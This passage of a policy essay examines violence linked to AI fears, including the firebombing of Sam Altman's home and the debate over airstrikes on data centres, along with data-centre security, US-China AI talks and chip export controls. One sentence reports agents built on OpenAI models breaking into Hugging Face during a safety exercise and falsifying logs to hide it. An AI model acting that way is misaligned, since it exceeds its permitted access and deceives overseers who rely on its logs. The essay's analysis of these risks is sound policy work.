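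Questionnaires also exaggerate support for violence. Sean Westwood and three colleagues tested this in *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (2022), using four survey experiments with 4,904 people. They described specific violent acts instead of asking about violence in general, and accounted for inattentive respondents. The median estimate of support for partisan violence fell from 18.5% in earlier research to 2.9%. Inattention had also made the relationship between support for violence and the traits thought to predict it look about four times as strong.

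Even 2.9% of American adults would be more than seven million people, and almost none of them attack anyone. A rise in this figure would be worrying, but nobody could use it to predict the number of future attacks.

*Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans' support for partisan violence* (Mernyk et al., 2022) reports experiments in which Democrats and Republicans greatly overestimated how many people on the other side supported violence. Telling them the real figures reduced their own support by 34%. Nobody has established that the result carries over from parties to AI. If it does, describing AI's critics as a violent movement could make violence more acceptable to people on both sides, so anyone who wants to calm the debate has a reason to describe the critics accurately.

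### Very few attackers among very many readers

Millions of people have heard extinction warnings and almost none of them have attacked anyone, as defenders of the warnings often point out. This shows that such warnings do not usually make people violent, but it does not show that they have no effect on the number of attacks.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 million Americans have heard that AI may kill everyone, that one of them would attack someone over AI each year without the warning, and that the warning triples the risk. There would then be three attacks a year, two of them caused by the warning, and the other 19,999,997 people would still be peaceful. Critics who say the warning caused most of the attacks and campaigners who say almost everyone who heard it was harmless could therefore both be right.

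There have been too few attacks to show which rate is closer to the truth. If attacks occur independently, a year with exactly two of them is almost as likely at the lower rate (18%) as at the higher one (22%).

Prevention is also difficult because so few readers become attackers. Suppose a test identified every future attacker and wrongly flagged only one reader in a thousand. In an audience of 20 million that included three future attackers, it would still flag about 20,000 harmless people. A moderator reading an ambiguous message on a public server has no test nearly that accurate.

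Looking backwards from an attacker creates a different problem. Reporters and police search his writings for a cause, and a man who wrote about AI for months will seem to have been driven by it. To learn whether the warnings made the difference, they would need to know what he would have done without them. People in a psychotic crisis often take the subject of their delusions from their surroundings. Without AI, Moreno-Gama might have fixated on another danger, or his illness might never have led to an attack.

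Several explanations fit the sequence of events. He had spent well over a year on PauseAI's server before the post of December 2025, and the darker essays appeared in the months when, according to his lawyers, his mental health was failing. This timing suggests that illness was the more immediate cause. But his long time on the server may also have prepared him to see his illness as a mission, and mental illness alone explains little, since the great majority of people who have it are not violent. If the document is his, fear of extinction very probably helped determine whom he attacked, but it is unknown whether that fear made him violent.

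Warnings about AI could be true even if they were shown to contribute to violence. People who expect a catastrophe have good reason to say so, because staying silent could lead to far more deaths than the warnings do. They can still choose to give desperate listeners something peaceful to do, such as writing to Congress. A speaker who blames a few named people, says that time has nearly run out and suggests no action leaves those listeners with fewer peaceful options.

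### Does accepting airstrikes mean accepting private attacks?

Some critics think that Yudkowsky's reasoning leads to private violence, whether or not he intends it. If superintelligence will kill everyone, and preventing that justifies risking nuclear war, it would seem to justify killing one person too. The comparison of expected losses used to judge an airstrike also doesn't depend on who carries out the attack. These critics argue that when governments refuse to act, a person who sincerely believes the premises has no reason left to refrain from violence.

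Americans have heard a similar argument about abortion. Paul Hill, who shot dead a doctor and his escort outside a Florida clinic in 1994, claimed to be defending unborn children. Millions of Americans share his belief that abortion is killing, yet attackers with that motive killed 11 people between 1993 and 2015. The main anti-abortion organisations condemned the murders. A person can sincerely and consistently believe that a great wrong is taking place and that he has no right to kill to stop it.

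One difference between state enforcement and private violence is authority. A government that enforces a ban acts under a public rule, whereas an individual who attacks an executive sets the rule, judges the case and carries out the punishment himself, in a matter that also concerns everyone else. Opponents of AI in the United States can vote, sue, protest and lobby, and they have already stopped many data centres by legal means, so their position differs from that of the rebels against tyrants whom defenders of private force sometimes cite.

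Accountability matters at least as much, because officials can call off a government's attack and other states can demand its evidence, but nobody can check a lone attacker's reasoning before he acts. A rule that allowed violence by anyone certain of a coming disaster would give the most freedom to the people whose certainty is least reliable. Lawyers for the man accused of attacking Altman's home say he was psychotic at the time.

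These reasons support some uses of state force better than others. They partly support force under a treaty that sets public limits and requires states to explain an attack. They give much less support to a preventive strike that one government orders on secret evidence, so anyone who defends such a strike cannot rely heavily on the difference between a state and a private person. This counts against the strike, but it does not give individuals a right to use force when the state has none.

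Private attacks would also fail if judged by their results. OpenAI would continue without any one executive, and so would its competitors. In the strike model, even a government that destroyed most of a rival's chips gained only one to five years, so a private attack would barely reduce the probability of catastrophe. Terrorist groups with far more people have achieved little. Max Abrahms, in *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), examined 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as terrorist organisations and found that they had achieved 7% of their 42 policy aims.

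Such attacks probably harm the campaign against AI. When the firebomb was thrown, Elmore was travelling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and she ended up answering questions about a man she did not know. In the experimental study *Does Violent Protest Backfire?* (2018), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg had people read about anti-racist protesters who attacked white nationalists. Readers considered the violent protesters less reasonable and supported them less, even though white nationalists were widely disliked. An attack on a company's staff could also lead the company to share less with outsiders, including those who check its systems for danger.

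Someone who opposed private violence only because of its likely results would have to change his mind if he became convinced that a particular attack would work. Objections based on authority and accountability do not depend on that prediction, so they are the better safeguard against a person who trusts his own predictions too much.

### What the campaign groups did

The groups immediately condemned the firebombing. PauseAI wished Altman and his family safety and called violence "antithetical to everything we stand for". Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, said violence and intimidation had no place in the debate.

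The rules against violence already existed, so the changes in the following days were mostly in enforcement. PauseAI banned Moreno-Gama's account. A moderator began deleting his messages, as the group normally does after a ban, but stopped on realising that investigators might need them. Discord, which runs the chat service, then banned him from the whole platform.

The larger changes had come earlier. Elmore had expelled the future founders of Stop AI from PauseAI because they wanted to engage in illegal civil disobedience. Her organisation vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messages. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025. Its five current leaders promise nonviolence in speech and action.

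Strict moderation protects a forum but can also end its contact with people who later turn violent. Moreno-Gama stopped posting on Stop AI's forum as soon as he learned that talk of violence would get him banned, so nobody there heard from him during the months before the attack. Keeping him would also have been risky, since other members might have listened to him and volunteers are not trained to treat a man in a mental health crisis. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that the attack made peaceful organising more important, "to give people something other than violence to do".

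## How governments and the AI field have responded

Nobody has yet bombed a data centre to stop AI, so governments have had more time to think about airstrikes than campaign groups had to respond to the firebombing of Altman's home. The case for bombing depends on four premises: that advanced AI threatens everyone or would give one country lasting dominance, that outsiders can recognise the threat in time, that bombing would end it, and that nothing milder would. Most official responses weaken only one of these premises.

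### The briefing of March 2023

On 30 March 2023, Peter Doocy of Fox News questioned President Biden's press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about AI, according to the American Presidency Project's transcript. He began with the open letter that called for a six-month pause, and asked whether the government would regulate AI. Jean-Pierre pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles from October 2022, and said that "a comprehensive process" was under way.

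Doocy then quoted an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked Jean-Pierre whether she agreed that this did not sound good. People in the room laughed. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" he went on. Jean-Pierre mentioned the comprehensive process again, said the government was taking the matter "very seriously", and thanked him "for the drama". The next reporter apologised for turning to "a little more serious topic", the detention of an American journalist in Russia.

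Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* identified the expert as Yudkowsky, but neither Doocy nor Jean-Pierre mentioned airstrikes or how anyone would enforce a ban. The exchange is good evidence that the White House did not treat the warning of extinction as an emergency, but it does not show that officials had considered bombing data centres and decided against it.

Dismissing Yudkowsky's argument means rejecting its first premise, that AI poses a mortal danger, and the rest of the argument depends on that premise. But Jean-Pierre gave no reason for thinking him wrong, so her answer could reassure only people who were not already worried. Biden's executive order later that year set reporting rules for the most powerful models, so the administration's response was not pure dismissal.

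### Protecting data centres

The United States government recognises 16 sectors of critical infrastructure, including energy and water. For each one, a federal agency studies the risks and can set minimum security requirements. AI data centres are not a separate sector, although the White House declared their construction a national security imperative in July 2025. In American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), Courtney Manning and her co-authors complain that several agencies therefore oversee data centres under different rules, and none would lead the response to an attack. They want the president to create a 17th sector, with federal security standards and a duty to report incidents. They also want enough spare capacity to move important work elsewhere if a site fails. They estimate that by 2030 this will cost at least $500 billion for computing capacity and $2 billion for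 defences, on top of what companies already plan to spend.

Manning and her co-authors are concerned that government agencies, hospitals and utilities now rely on AI for everyday work, which would stop if the computers did. They are not worried about superintelligence. They accept that data centres are valuable enough for an enemy to attack, and try to limit what an attack would achieve.

The report predicts that attacks on American soil will come more often from Americans than from foreign states. It says protesters and anti-AI groups have already used homemade explosives against data centres, and that intelligence agencies have warned that attacks could escalate. For this it cites one Wired article, from May 2026, about police warnings of "anti-tech extremism", and it does not say how many attacks there have been. It also cites a survey in which 61% of data centre professionals called physical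 security a leading threat, up from 40% in 2024, though this measures the industry's concern rather than how often attacks happen.

Karl Mueller of RAND, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describes three ways a country can avert an attack on its AGI projects. It can protect them so that an attack looks likely to fail. It can threaten to retaliate, although that works badly against untraceable sabotage. Or it can reassure its rival, for example by being open about its work or sharing some of the technology.

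Protecting data centres can make it harder to reassure a rival. Guards and background checks help against arsonists and should not worry the Chinese government, but spare capacity is harder to justify to a rival. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and builds another 100 elsewhere as a backup. If an attack destroys half of the total, the country still has as much as it started with. Until then it has 200 units, and its rival has no way of knowing whether half of them will stand idle. The backup would probably be used, since Manning and her co-authors write that demand for AI computing already exceeds supply. Using it would speed up the work the rival fears.

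American policy on retaliating for attacks on data centres is unclear, at least for those abroad. According to Manning and her co-authors, no legal framework defines what the US government owes to privately owned American AI sites abroad, which several countries plan to host. Congress has ordered the Pentagon to study how to deter cyberattacks on the data systems the armed forces use, and to finish by December 2026.

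### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments had begun to discuss the dangers of AI well before Stokes wrote his report. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) traces the talks to a 2023 meeting near San Francisco. A large American delegation went to Switzerland the next year. Four people who were there said the Chinese side treated runaway AI as an academic question and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The two countries still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

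Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks but found it uninterested. The administration changed its mind in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model whose ability to break into computer systems alarmed the American and Chinese governments. In September, a few weeks after the Chinese state press attacked Stokes's report, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that they also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November. The Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to use the term.

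Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side in the talks with China, described the plan in a November speech. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. The channel would let each side promptly warn the other about serious incidents.

Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* gave examples of incidents that might lead the two countries to use the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, getting into computers in either country without permission. In a similar case, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide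 what they had done. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

If an American agent did that to a Chinese hospital, officials in Beijing might well conclude that the United States had attacked them. A quick warning would give them another explanation before they decided how to respond. The channel is based on the premise that AI can escape its developers' control, and it makes a government less likely to mistake an accident for an act of war.

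For this to work, each government must first learn of the accident. Triolo pointed out that both would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. The other government also has to believe the warning, which is harder, because a government that had deliberately carried out a cyberattack could use the same channel to call it an accident. As of 17 November, the dialogue's next round had not yet taken place, and public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

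Even a communication channel that worked perfectly would do little to ease the fear that one country is about to gain lasting dominance, which underlies both MAIM and Stokes's scenario. None of the experts' examples involves a laboratory close to AGI, and a government that thought it was winning would be unlikely to tell its rival. Comparing test methods might help a little, since each side would learn how the other judges what a model can do.

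Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The official Chinese version is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump their countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement contains the agreement Bessent described.

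If both countries keep to the agreement, neither will let a machine decide to start a war. It would not protect a data centre, though, because a president who ordered an airstrike after reading an intelligence report would provide the human involvement it calls for.

An international ban of the kind Yudkowsky wants seems no closer. Trump said at the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which he called "almost completely good". He also said that he and Xi both want regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The two statements are compatible if he meant that each country should make its own rules. He and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December.

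### Withholding chips

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department made it harder for Chinese companies to use advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the company has its headquarters in the United States. The rule took effect on the day the two presidents met. China's commerce ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" and threatened countermeasures. Chinese companies can still buy the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, under licence, but Bessent said they had ordered few because China was trying to develop its own chips.

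Of all the official responses, export controls have the most in common with the case for a first strike. Both are based on the beliefs that Chinese AI is a danger to the United States, that the way to stop it is to limit China's chips, and that America should stay ahead. Bessent called the lead of American laboratories the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. But the case for a strike also depends on the premise that only force can slow a rival down, while export controls are meant to do so without force. A government can also refuse a sale without claiming self-defence.

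Over several years, slower growth can reduce a country's compute more than a single attack. The table uses the earlier example of an invented country that has 100 units of compute and doubles its stock every year. One column shows its stock if an enemy destroys 90 units at the start, and the last column shows its stock if nobody attacks but controls cut growth to 50% a year.

| Years | No interference | One strike | Slower growth |
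|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 110 | 150 |
| 2 | 400 | 310 | 225 |
| 3 | 800 | 710 | 338 |

The strike does more harm than the controls in the first year and less from the second year on. It is uncertain whether real controls would slow China by nearly this much, and they will lose their effect if Chinese companies learn to make equally good chips, though Bessent thinks those companies are probably many years behind. Controls also do not affect existing chips, so they cannot help a president who believes that China will reach AGI next month, which is the situation that advocates of a strike have in mind.

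The controls have also made diplomacy harder. In Switzerland, the Chinese delegation wanted to discuss them, while the Americans wanted to discuss runaway AI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American efforts to slow Chinese companies, and the competition around them, have held back an international framework for safe AI. Distrust would have made such a framework difficult anyway, as Sullivan's remark about traps suggests. But in November the United States tightened the chip rules in the same week that it asked China to trust its warnings about accidents.

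For people who fear extinction, controls on China address only half the problem, because American laboratories keep developing AI. Some politicians and AI executives have begun to say so. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay in which he found it hard to imagine people controlling a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. In 2025 he had co-written *Superintelligence Strategy*, which predicts that states will restrain one another through sabotage. In the passages of the essay that VOA quotes, he urges AI researchers to leave the "default path".

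Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence before 2027. Her proposal is close to Yudkowsky's aim but does not include airstrikes. An American law would not bind Chinese companies, and Scher and colleagues estimated that the closest Chinese competitor could catch up in about six months. The law would, however, remove China's reason to fear American dominance. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that if the policy began in the United States, China would need to see that America was not seeking an advantage.

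### Researchers' proposals for a less dangerous race

In March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND asked a Senate subcommittee what the government would do if an AI company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of human programmers. In his testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), he warned that such a model could upset the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace.

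In *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation*, two of his colleagues, Chase and Marcellino (2025), examine how China and the United States would behave. They suggest starting with small confidence-building steps, expert working groups, and "Track 1.5" dialogues, in which officials meet outside specialists without formally negotiating. They argue that "at least some degree of cooperation" would probably leave both countries better able to avoid outcomes neither wants, though they expect this to require deliberate diplomacy, as RAND reported. They accept that AGI could raise the risk of war but reject the idea that the rivals have nothing to gain from each other. Root's later model of the race fits their argument, because cooperation became possible in it only once he added dangers that both countries share. Expert meetings and dialogues are slow, however, and a government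 that expects AGI within a year may think it has no time for them.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that ordinary arms control can work. Military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors would need access to a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable with features such as special hardware or watermarks that others can verify. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid being shut out of large markets.

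Such a cartel might reassure a government that a particular data centre was not running weapons. It would offer less reassurance about AGI, because the system rivals fear most would probably come from a commercial laboratory and be classed as civilian until someone found a military use for it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), which grew out of a meeting of about 80 people in the US Capitol in September 2025, is mainly about preparation at home. Like Stokes, the federation wants the government to rehearse crises. Its scenarios include misuse by private groups, loss of control, the rapid spread of AI into sensitive fields, and escalation driven by AI, but not an American attack on a rival's data centres. The federation also wants officials to define in advance which AI abilities matter, such as automating much of AI research.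 A clear definition would help the intelligence agencies, since nobody has defined what they should be looking for, but it would be just as useful to someone planning a strike.

### The objection to talk of an AGI war

Some people at the Capitol meeting thought the discussion premature because they considered AGI too incoherent or too distant an idea to deserve sustained attention from policymakers. Even Sam Altman has called AGI "not a super useful term". Others objected to describing the competition between the US and China as a simple race. American companies stress breakthroughs at the frontier, while China puts more weight on spreading AI through its existing industries, so the two may not have the same goal.

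The claim that AGI is distant has become harder to defend since then, because by May 2026 both governments were worried enough about one model to revive their talks. The claim that AGI is an incoherent idea is easier to defend. If abilities arrive one at a time and in different places, no single data centre contains what a strike would have to destroy. This counts against bombing even if the technology is powerful and arrives soon. But calling the idea confused will not protect anyone from leaders who believe in it, and Chase and Marcellino want the two sides to meet because of those leaders.

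James Fearon's objection does not depend on when AGI arrives. He doubts that AGI would overcome nuclear deterrence, and thinks its main danger is that it could help individuals and small groups make biological, chemical or radiological weapons, or turn a society against itself. Bombing a rival's largest data centres would be a poor defence against that, because a small group could do the damage with a copy of a finished model, which takes far fewer chips to run than to train.
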